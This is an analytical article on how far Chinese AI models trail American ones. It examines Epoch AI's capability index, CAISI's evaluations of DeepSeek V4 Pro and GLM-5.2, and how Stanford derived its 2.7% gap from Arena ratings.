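These models are all older than the ones in Artificial Analysis's October comparison. The three American models are less than a point apart, with intervals about six points wide, so it's unclear which of them is best. The two countries' top models are 5 points apart.

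Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on each day from 2023 to late 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model then available and counted how long ago an American model had first beaten its score by more than one point. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

The 14-month maximum comes from a single model, GPT-4. It came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

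Open-weight models seem to have done better in early 2026. Between January and late May they trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The best of them were Chinese, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven-month lag for China, because the two studies used different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The open-weight study counted a model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the bootstrap samples. This rule favors the follower, and noisier data make the lag look shorter. When the follower's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

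In the same study, the estimated average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent pace, 8 points takes nearly seven months. The "four months" of early 2026 could therefore equally have been six or seven, so it is weak evidence that the gap had narrowed.

Open-weight models and Chinese models were also different groups for much of the earlier period. In July 2024 the American company Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which has an ECI of 129.0, one point below the best closed model. The best Chinese model at the time scored 125.3.

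### From points to months

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with the 6 points a year Epoch AI found for the non-reasoning models that led before them. Dividing a gap in points by 14 and multiplying by 12 converts it to months at the recent rate, so the 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is a little over four months.

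The same conversion turns the width of a model's interval into months of progress. The interval for o3 is 3.2 points wide, or nearly three months. For Claude Fable 5 it is 6.4 points, or five and a half months. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, it runs from 140.5 to 157.8, or about 15 months. The index therefore usually can't support a claim that one model is two months behind another.

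The jumps between releases make things worse. The question of when China caught up with o3 has at least three answers in the September data:

- Kimi K2 Thinking came within one point of o3's score in November 2025, a lag of under seven months.
- Kimi K2.5 was the first to exceed the score, in January 2026, after more than nine months.
- If o3's true position is at the top of its interval, the first Chinese model to pass it was Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026, after eleven and a half months.

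The first of these dates also depends on when someone checks the index. In the data behind the seven-month estimate, Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points behind o3 and didn't count as having matched it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the whole index is fitted together, so a model's value can shift when other models' results are added, even if its own don't change.

The lag also depends on how it is defined. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, compares three methods. The first measures the lag from the frontier model that scored just below the Chinese model, which overstates it. The second measures from the frontier model that scored just above, which understates it. The third fits a trend line to the frontier and measures from the date when the line reached the Chinese model's score. For Kimi K2.5, the first method gives 7.6 months (from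 o3-pro), the second 5.7 (from GPT-5) and the third 7.3. scaling01 prefers the trend line because it treats both sides alike, but concedes that it can hide a sudden change of pace.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag looks too short. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called that broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. But DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2, which the frontier trend reached about nine months before the model's release in April 2026. The ends of the score's interval give a lag of roughly seven and a half to 11 months. DeepSeek named GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as comparable models. On the index, V4 Pro is level with Claude Opus 4.5 but about 4 points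 below the other two.

The seven-month figure, on the other hand, is the lag of China's best model at any given time, not of a single company's models. When V4 Pro came out, China's best model was Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.0.

One advantage of measuring the gap in months is that the result depends less on how the scale is spaced than a gap in points does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on it, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The lag in months depends on the order of the models and their release dates,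 so stretching one part of the scale would change the gap in points but leave the lag almost the same.

### One ability or several

The index's single number is a good summary only if results in programming, mathematics and other subjects rise together, which they largely do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was only slightly lower for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) than for those from the same category (0.79).

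The original method also predicted most individual results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the method's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. Some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

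Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation, as a general ability would. The second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and the lowest was GPT-5.

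The two models that anchor the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are close to opposite ends of this second dimension. The 20 points between them therefore measure a difference in specialities as well as general progress. If the index gained many more computer-use benchmarks, the underlying distance between the anchors could shrink but would still be defined as 20 points. Every other gap in points would then grow. Lags in months would change much less, because the frontier's yearly rise in points would grow by the same proportion.

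The analysis had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which makes its results less certain. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by having 65 language models answer all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They tested how well different statistical models could predict a language model's results on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted. Their preferred statistical model gives each language model a general ability and several narrower ones, and lets each question depend on the narrower abilities to a different extent. Given a language model's answers to 16 questions, it predicted the unseen task scores with an average error below 7 percentage points, and with 128 questions the error was below 6.

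This version beat a one-ability model, so the extra dimensions contain real information. But Krumdick and colleagues kept a general ability that affects every question, because they found strong evidence of one in their data. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, which now make up the whole frontier, although a preliminary check suggested the findings apply to them too.

A refit of ECI-style data with four abilities instead of one supports the same conclusion. The four are roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests, and together they predict left-out scores better than a single number does. However, most models have so few scores that many different combinations of abilities explain them equally well, so the analyst has to add constraints to get a single answer, such as assuming that each release in a model family improves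 on the last. A single number is cruder but requires fewer of these assumptions.

Chinese and American models may have different strengths, which a single overall score would hide. A Chinese model could match an American one in mathematics but trail it badly in long practical tasks, and the overall gap would fall somewhere in between, describing neither. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from a general fit but recalculates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. A model can then have an ECI of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. A field score needs only two informative benchmarks, so it is likely to be less precise than the general one.

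Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much, but the question is still open. A single deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working separately on many skills because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The second possibility fits Lambert's argument that laboratories train on practice versions of popular tests, and the existence of Claudiness is slight evidence for it. If it is correct, the index would be a poor guide to tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

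### Where the scores come from

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two kinds of data. Epoch AI's own tests use a consistent setup, while results from outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. Some of the outside results come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that relying on those alone could bias the index, so it adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not a model scores well.

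That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The remaining bias should be largest for models with few independent results. The published intervals don't account for it, because resampling inflated scores produces a narrow interval around an inflated estimate.

A subtler bias comes from effort settings. The index gives each model one value, using its best score on each benchmark, whichever setting produced it. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best of the four would be about 3 points too high on average. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that is worth about 1.2 ECI points near the middle of the curve, or one month of progress if it happened on every benchmark.

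The real effect is probably smaller, since the highest effort setting is usually the best. The effect may still favour American models slightly. In the dataset behind the seven-month estimate, Epoch AI listed GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high effort, while the Chinese models mostly had one setting each, sometimes repeated on different hosts.

Two other biases probably have the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

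## A government test with unpublished questions: CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran every test itself when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, whereas many of the scores behind Epoch AI's index come from developers or other outside sources. CAISI's results, published on 1 May, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the two organisations mostly tested different things.

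### The tests and the rules

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains. These are the results, with each model at its highest effort setting.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
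| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Fitted rating** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** |

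CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard hacking challenges, in which a model typically must break into software to find a hidden string of text. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

The two non-public tests are PortBench, which CAISI built, and the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles. Some press coverage wrongly described the hacking benchmark as non-public.

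On tasks that take many steps, every model used the same simple harness, which lets a model reason, use a tool, look at the result and continue. CAISI also gave every model the same budget, measured in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

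Total input counts text again each time the harness resends it to the model. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens, and the harness sends it 5 million in total. The model has then used 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about half the budget of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The budget for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond was 1 million. An equal budget stops a model from winning just by using more tokens, but it can cut off a model that needs more text to reach the same answer.

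### From single items to a rating

CAISI's formula for the chance that model i solves item j is pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the item's difficulty. Psychometricians call this a one-parameter model because items differ only in difficulty. It has no slopes like those in Epoch AI's formula, so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well.

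To see what determines a rating, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model solved the item and 0 if it failed, and let wⱼ be the item's weight. In a standard maximum-likelihood fit, a model's ability is the value of θᵢ for which

Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼσ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

The left side is the model's actual weighted score. The right side is the score the formula predicts for a model of ability θᵢ, and the fit adjusts θᵢ until the two sides are equal. The ability estimate depends only on the model's total score, not on which items it solved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores.

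If two models attempt the same items, the one with the higher weighted average always gets the higher rating, so CAISI's ratings depend on the choice of tests and weights as much as the Artificial Analysis index does. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that today's models no longer need to take.

On the published scale, every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving an item by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek solves an item half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a harder item 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time.

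The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single item. The gap in odds over a whole benchmark is smaller because a benchmark mixes easy and hard items. Even on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap is widest, GPT-5.5's overall odds are only about five times DeepSeek's. Suppose DeepSeek solves a third of the items 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every item, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time and average about 68%. Its odds on the benchmark as a whole would be only about twice DeepSeek's.

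The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is 460 ± 40 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 ± 54 points, so the ratings don't show which of the two is better.

### How 800 points becomes eight months

CAISI plots each model's rating against its release date and draws one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if its rating is higher than that of every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart. If the American line is R = a + bt, where t is the date, a Chinese model released at time t₀ with rating R has a lag of

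t₀ − (R − a)/b.

For example, if the American line passed 800 at the end of August 2025, a Chinese model that reached 800 at the end of April 2026 would be eight months behind. Comparing individual models gives a similar lag. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

If GPT-5's rating is close to DeepSeek's 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 55 to 60 a month. At that pace, DeepSeek's interval of ± 28 points equals only about two weeks in either direction. The lag is less certain than this suggests, because the interval doesn't account for how the result might change with a different set of tests from the nine used.

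The lines also don't have to be parallel. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described CAISI's chart as showing a gap that widens over time. If so, "about eight months" is a typical lag for the period, and the latest lag could be larger.

### Three tests produce most of the gap

Plain averages of the published scores show where DeepSeek falls behind.

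| Tests included | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 14.4 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 88.9 | 81.3 | 79.9 | 9.0 |
| Also without CTF-Archive-Diamond | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 4.0 |

PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond account for more than 80% of GPT-5.5's lead. Without them, the lead shrinks to 4 points, and DeepSeek moves slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

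CAISI's weights increase the influence of these three tests. The five domains count equally, and among the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only one for cyber. If the weights applied to these nine tests alone, those two would each count for 20% of the total, PortBench for 10%, and each mathematics test for less than 7%. GPT-5.5's lead would then be 20 points instead of 14. The actual weights differ a little because CAISI's fit also includes older benchmarks.

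The choice of tests can therefore change the gap between two models by much more than the stated margin of ± 28 points. Opus 4.6 is 199 rating points ahead of DeepSeek on all nine tests. On the remaining six, their average scores are within a point of each other, whether each test or each domain counts equally, so a rating based on those six alone would put them roughly level. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so DeepSeek's lag on those six tests could be as short as two months, though it would be longer if an earlier American model had also reached that level.

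The 4-point figure isn't a better estimate of the gap than the 14-point one, because most of the tests that remain after leaving out the three with the widest gaps are saturated. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek all scored at least 90% on GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests. DeepSeek scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, so no model could beat it there by more than 4 points.

Two well-known public tests in that set, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, are more informative because models still have room to improve on them. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 5 on FrontierScience, compared with 33 to 39 points on the other three tests, which are less familiar.

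One rating can't represent such an uneven profile. Opus 4.6 scored lower than DeepSeek on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests), although the one-parameter model predicts that its 199-point advantage should put it ahead on every test. Most of those differences are small enough to be chance, but with an advantage that large, Opus should have scored higher on at least some of the four.

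### DeepSeek's own choice of tests

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 benchmarks. Of the 21 with scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, V4 Pro wins eight and loses 13, but five of the losses are by less than 1.3 points, and several of the wins are large. On the 20 tests scored out of 100, V4 Pro is ahead by an average of 1 point. On CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points higher, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given item.

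Both comparisons use the same two models, so different opponents can't explain this contrast. The tests mostly differ, with only GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified in both sets. DeepSeek's wins come mainly from factual questions, competition mathematics and programming contests. Its set has no hacking test, abstract puzzles or equivalent of PortBench.

Besides choosing the tests, DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a special prompt for mathematics to get it to reason in more depth.

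CAISI took DeepSeek's reported scores to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier, but in the text of its report DeepSeek put its own lag on reasoning at three to six months. DeepSeek also mentioned an internal evaluation of agent tasks, in which V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro. DeepSeek's internal tests therefore gave a less flattering result than the public benchmarks in its main table, and a result closer to CAISI's.

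### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders can't rerun a test whose questions are secret, so they can't check that way whether CAISI made a mistake in PortBench or whether the test happened to suit American models. This objection applies to about half of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek. The lead adds up to 130 percentage points across all nine tests, and 67 of those points come from PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The widest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

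DeepSeek's 32% on that test is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used the fitted model to estimate the rest. CAISI didn't say how many it ran or give a margin of error, so the true score could be some way from 32%. But GPT-5.5 would still lead overall. Its average lead would fall from 14.4 points to 12.9 if DeepSeek had matched Opus 4.6's 46%, and to 11.4 if the test were left out.

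Brand and Lambert also object to the harness. They argue that coding models learn to work inside products such as Claude Code, so a basic command line with a fixed budget doesn't bring out their full ability. They would test each model in the harness that suits it best, with a prompt written for it. As evidence that simple setups understate what models can do, they cite the software project Bun, which has been moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes. Such tests suggest that models can't yet do this kind of work.

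This would distort the gap only if the harness lowered some models' scores more than others'. The SWE-Bench Verified results are some evidence that it did. In DeepSeek's table, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are almost level, at 80.6% and 80.8%. In CAISI's, they scored 74% and 79%. CAISI says its results on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets, but V4 Pro's score was almost 7 points lower and Opus's only about 2.

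DeepSeek's own harness was also very simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, so simplicity probably doesn't explain the 7-point loss. The token budget could, since DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps. A similar loss on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond would explain only about a fifth of the gap on each, although a tight budget might lower scores more on longer tasks.

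CAISI's main argument that its setup wasn't faulty is that it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, getting 90% against DeepSeek's 90.1%. This is good evidence that the copy of the model on CAISI's servers was working properly. But GPQA's multiple-choice questions don't require tools, a harness or a long series of steps, so the result can't establish whether CAISI's setup was fair on PortBench or the hacking challenges.

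CAISI's neutrality is also open to question. Its parent agency, NIST, lists among CAISI's tasks an assessment of "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems", so NIST regards the Chinese models as an adversary's. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. That would prevent it from dropping a test because DeepSeek did well on it, but it could still have chosen the kinds of test on which Chinese models were already weak. CAISI had reason to know which those were, because its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST published in late 2025, found that the model trailed older American models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, on hacking and software tasks that require many steps.

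This choice may also have an innocent explanation, since a government agency concerned with national security has good reason to measure hacking ability, whichever country does better at it. Other evidence suggests that CAISI's figure isn't a product of bias. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different method and mostly different tests, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a similar lag of about nine months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones.

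Brand and Lambert used Epoch AI's index to make the opposite point, since it has shown open models three to seven months behind closed ones since early 2025. That range is for the best open model at each date, and V4 Pro trailed Kimi K2.6 on the index, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than that.

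### GLM-5.2 in July

CAISI completed its next overall assessment of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The table gives standard errors, which are roughly half as wide as the 95% margins on the May ratings.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
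|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
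| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

The pattern is much the same as in May. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by an average of 11.6 points over the nine tests, and the first three account for 83% of that. On the other six, the average lead is about 3 points. Unpublished questions can't be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond are both public. The first three tests all require a model to work through a long technical task with tools.

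CAISI changed the tests, so the drop from eight months to six isn't a clean measure of Chinese progress. It added ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ARC-AGI-2 is missing from both the table and the fit. The report counts 15 benchmarks in the fit, and the nine in the table plus six older ones it lists account for all 15.

GLM-5.2 also isn't clearly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. It leads by an average of 1.5 points on the eight tests they share, and more than half of that lead comes from the hacking test on which DeepSeek's score is an estimate. Each of the other seven differences is less than 1.5 times its standard error. CAISI was suitably cautious in calling GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

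CAISI took some care to show GLM-5.2 at its best. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests and ran the weights on its own servers in a compressed format that Z.ai itself seems to use for its customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, which kept them from blocking hacking tasks. The American results therefore measure what the models can do, and may overstate what an ordinary customer can get from them.

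Z.ai, like DeepSeek, had described its model more favourably than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use a similar number of tokens. CAISI cited its own software test, PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42%. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on it in May.

The July chart puts a shaded 95% confidence band around each country's trend line. CAISI uses a Working–Hotelling band, which covers the whole line at once. It rejects any straight line that leaves the band at any point, so the band has to be wider than one that covers a single date. At each date, it extends above and below the fitted line by

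√(2F) × the standard error of the line at that date,

where F is a value from a standard statistical table that depends on the number of models. With eight leading models, for instance, the multiplier is about 3.2, compared with 2.4 for a single date. The band is narrowest in the middle of the data and widest at the ends, where the newest models are. It allows for uncertainty about where the trend line runs, but it also assumes that the trend is straight and that the tests are the right ones.

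CAISI doesn't appear to have published an overall rating of a Chinese model since then. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute later in July, covered only hacking.

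## Votes between pairs of answers: Arena and the 2.7% gap

CAISI, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly use tasks with a right answer or a list of criteria. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, asks visitors to compare two anonymous answers and vote for one or declare a tie. By 22 November 2026, its main text board had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Stanford's 2.7% gap comes from an earlier version of that board.

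### From votes to ratings

Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. It now fits a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together from all the votes, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, set out the formula. Each model has a positive strength π, and

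P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Arena publishes ratings, R, on a logarithmic scale on which π is proportional to 10^(R/400). Putting this into the formula gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d = R_A − R_B.

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should get 64% of the votes, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. With a 400-point lead, it should get 91%. Leads also add up, so the fit can compare models that were never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should get 76% of the votes against it.

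Voters tend to prefer long answers with a lot of formatting. Arena's usual correction, style control, adds terms for this to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = (ln 10 / 400)(R_A − R_B) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Each z measures a difference in style, such as how much longer A's answer is or how many more headings it has, and the fit estimates the β values along with the ratings. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company used the same technique in May 2026 to correct for two biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

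Each rating has a 95% interval. For a model with evenly matched opponents, the margin is roughly ± 680/√n points after n votes. On a November leaderboard, Arena rated Google's top model 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and Google's second-highest model 1522 ± 5 after 20,779.

The board also gives each model a range of ranks. The best rank places the model behind only those whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst also places it behind every model whose interval overlaps its own. Both Google models had a range of 1 to 3. Kimi K3, in 20th place, had a range of 11 to 32.

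### How 39 points became 2.7%

Stanford HAI exported Arena's ratings in March 2026, with style control on. Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model at 1503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was the top Chinese one at 1464. Putting the 39-point difference into the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556,

so the American model should get about 56 of every 100 votes between the two.

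Stanford's 2.7% is 39 divided by 1464. That percentage has no fixed meaning, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If Arena added 1000 to every rating, the two models would be at 2503 and 2464, and the gap would be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1000, the gap would be 8.4%. The prediction would stay at 56% in both cases, because the formula uses only the difference between the ratings.

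The same chapter of Stanford's report compares closed models with open-weight ones. These are its main comparisons, with the vote shares the formula predicts.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Stanford's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
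| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed over open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

Stanford gives the last gap as 3.3% elsewhere in the chapter. Dividing 49 by the lower rating gives 3.4% and dividing it by the higher one gives 3.3%, which probably explains the difference.

A gap given as a percentage of ratings is also easy to confuse with a gap in test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points" in May 2023. The earlier figures look like differences between test scores, which are in a different unit. The gap probably did shrink a great deal after 2023, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

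### What "effectively closed" can mean

Stanford's summary states that the US–China performance gap "has effectively closed". It puts the top American model's lead at 2.7% and says the gap fluctuated in single digits over the past year. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had "largely closed", and Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had nearly closed it.

The gap was too large to be a statistical tie. Cherry AI's automatic copy of the leaderboard from 29 March gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1504 ± 6. Even if the ByteDance model's margin was ± 10, the gap would be about 39 ± 12 points.

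The gap between US and Chinese models grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford calls this gap "effectively closed", but says the gap between closed and open-weight models, which was 49 points in March, has "reopened". The higher-rated model's expected share of votes is 56% with a 39-point gap and 57% with a 49-point gap.

"Single digits" is also a weak condition, because almost any gap between two good models would meet it. A 10% lead over a model rated 1464 would be 146 points, which corresponds to winning 70% of the votes between the two.

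The safest reading is that someone comparing the two models on one everyday request would often have no strong preference. But the American model could get a 56% share either by being slightly better at everything, or by being equally good on 89% of requests and winning every time on the other 11%. A single rating can't distinguish these cases, and the second would matter a lot to anyone whose work falls in that 11%.

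The gap looks larger when converted to months. In Stanford's figures, the top American rating rose from 1405 to 1503 in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is about five months of progress, close to several of the estimates from tests.

The next item in the summary of Stanford's report warns, citing work by Singh and colleagues, that a high position on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform instead of general capability.

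### Private tests and unequal treatment

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

Their best-known finding is that developers could privately test several anonymous versions of an unreleased model, look at the scores and publish only one. Between January and March 2025 the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so the counts are approximate.

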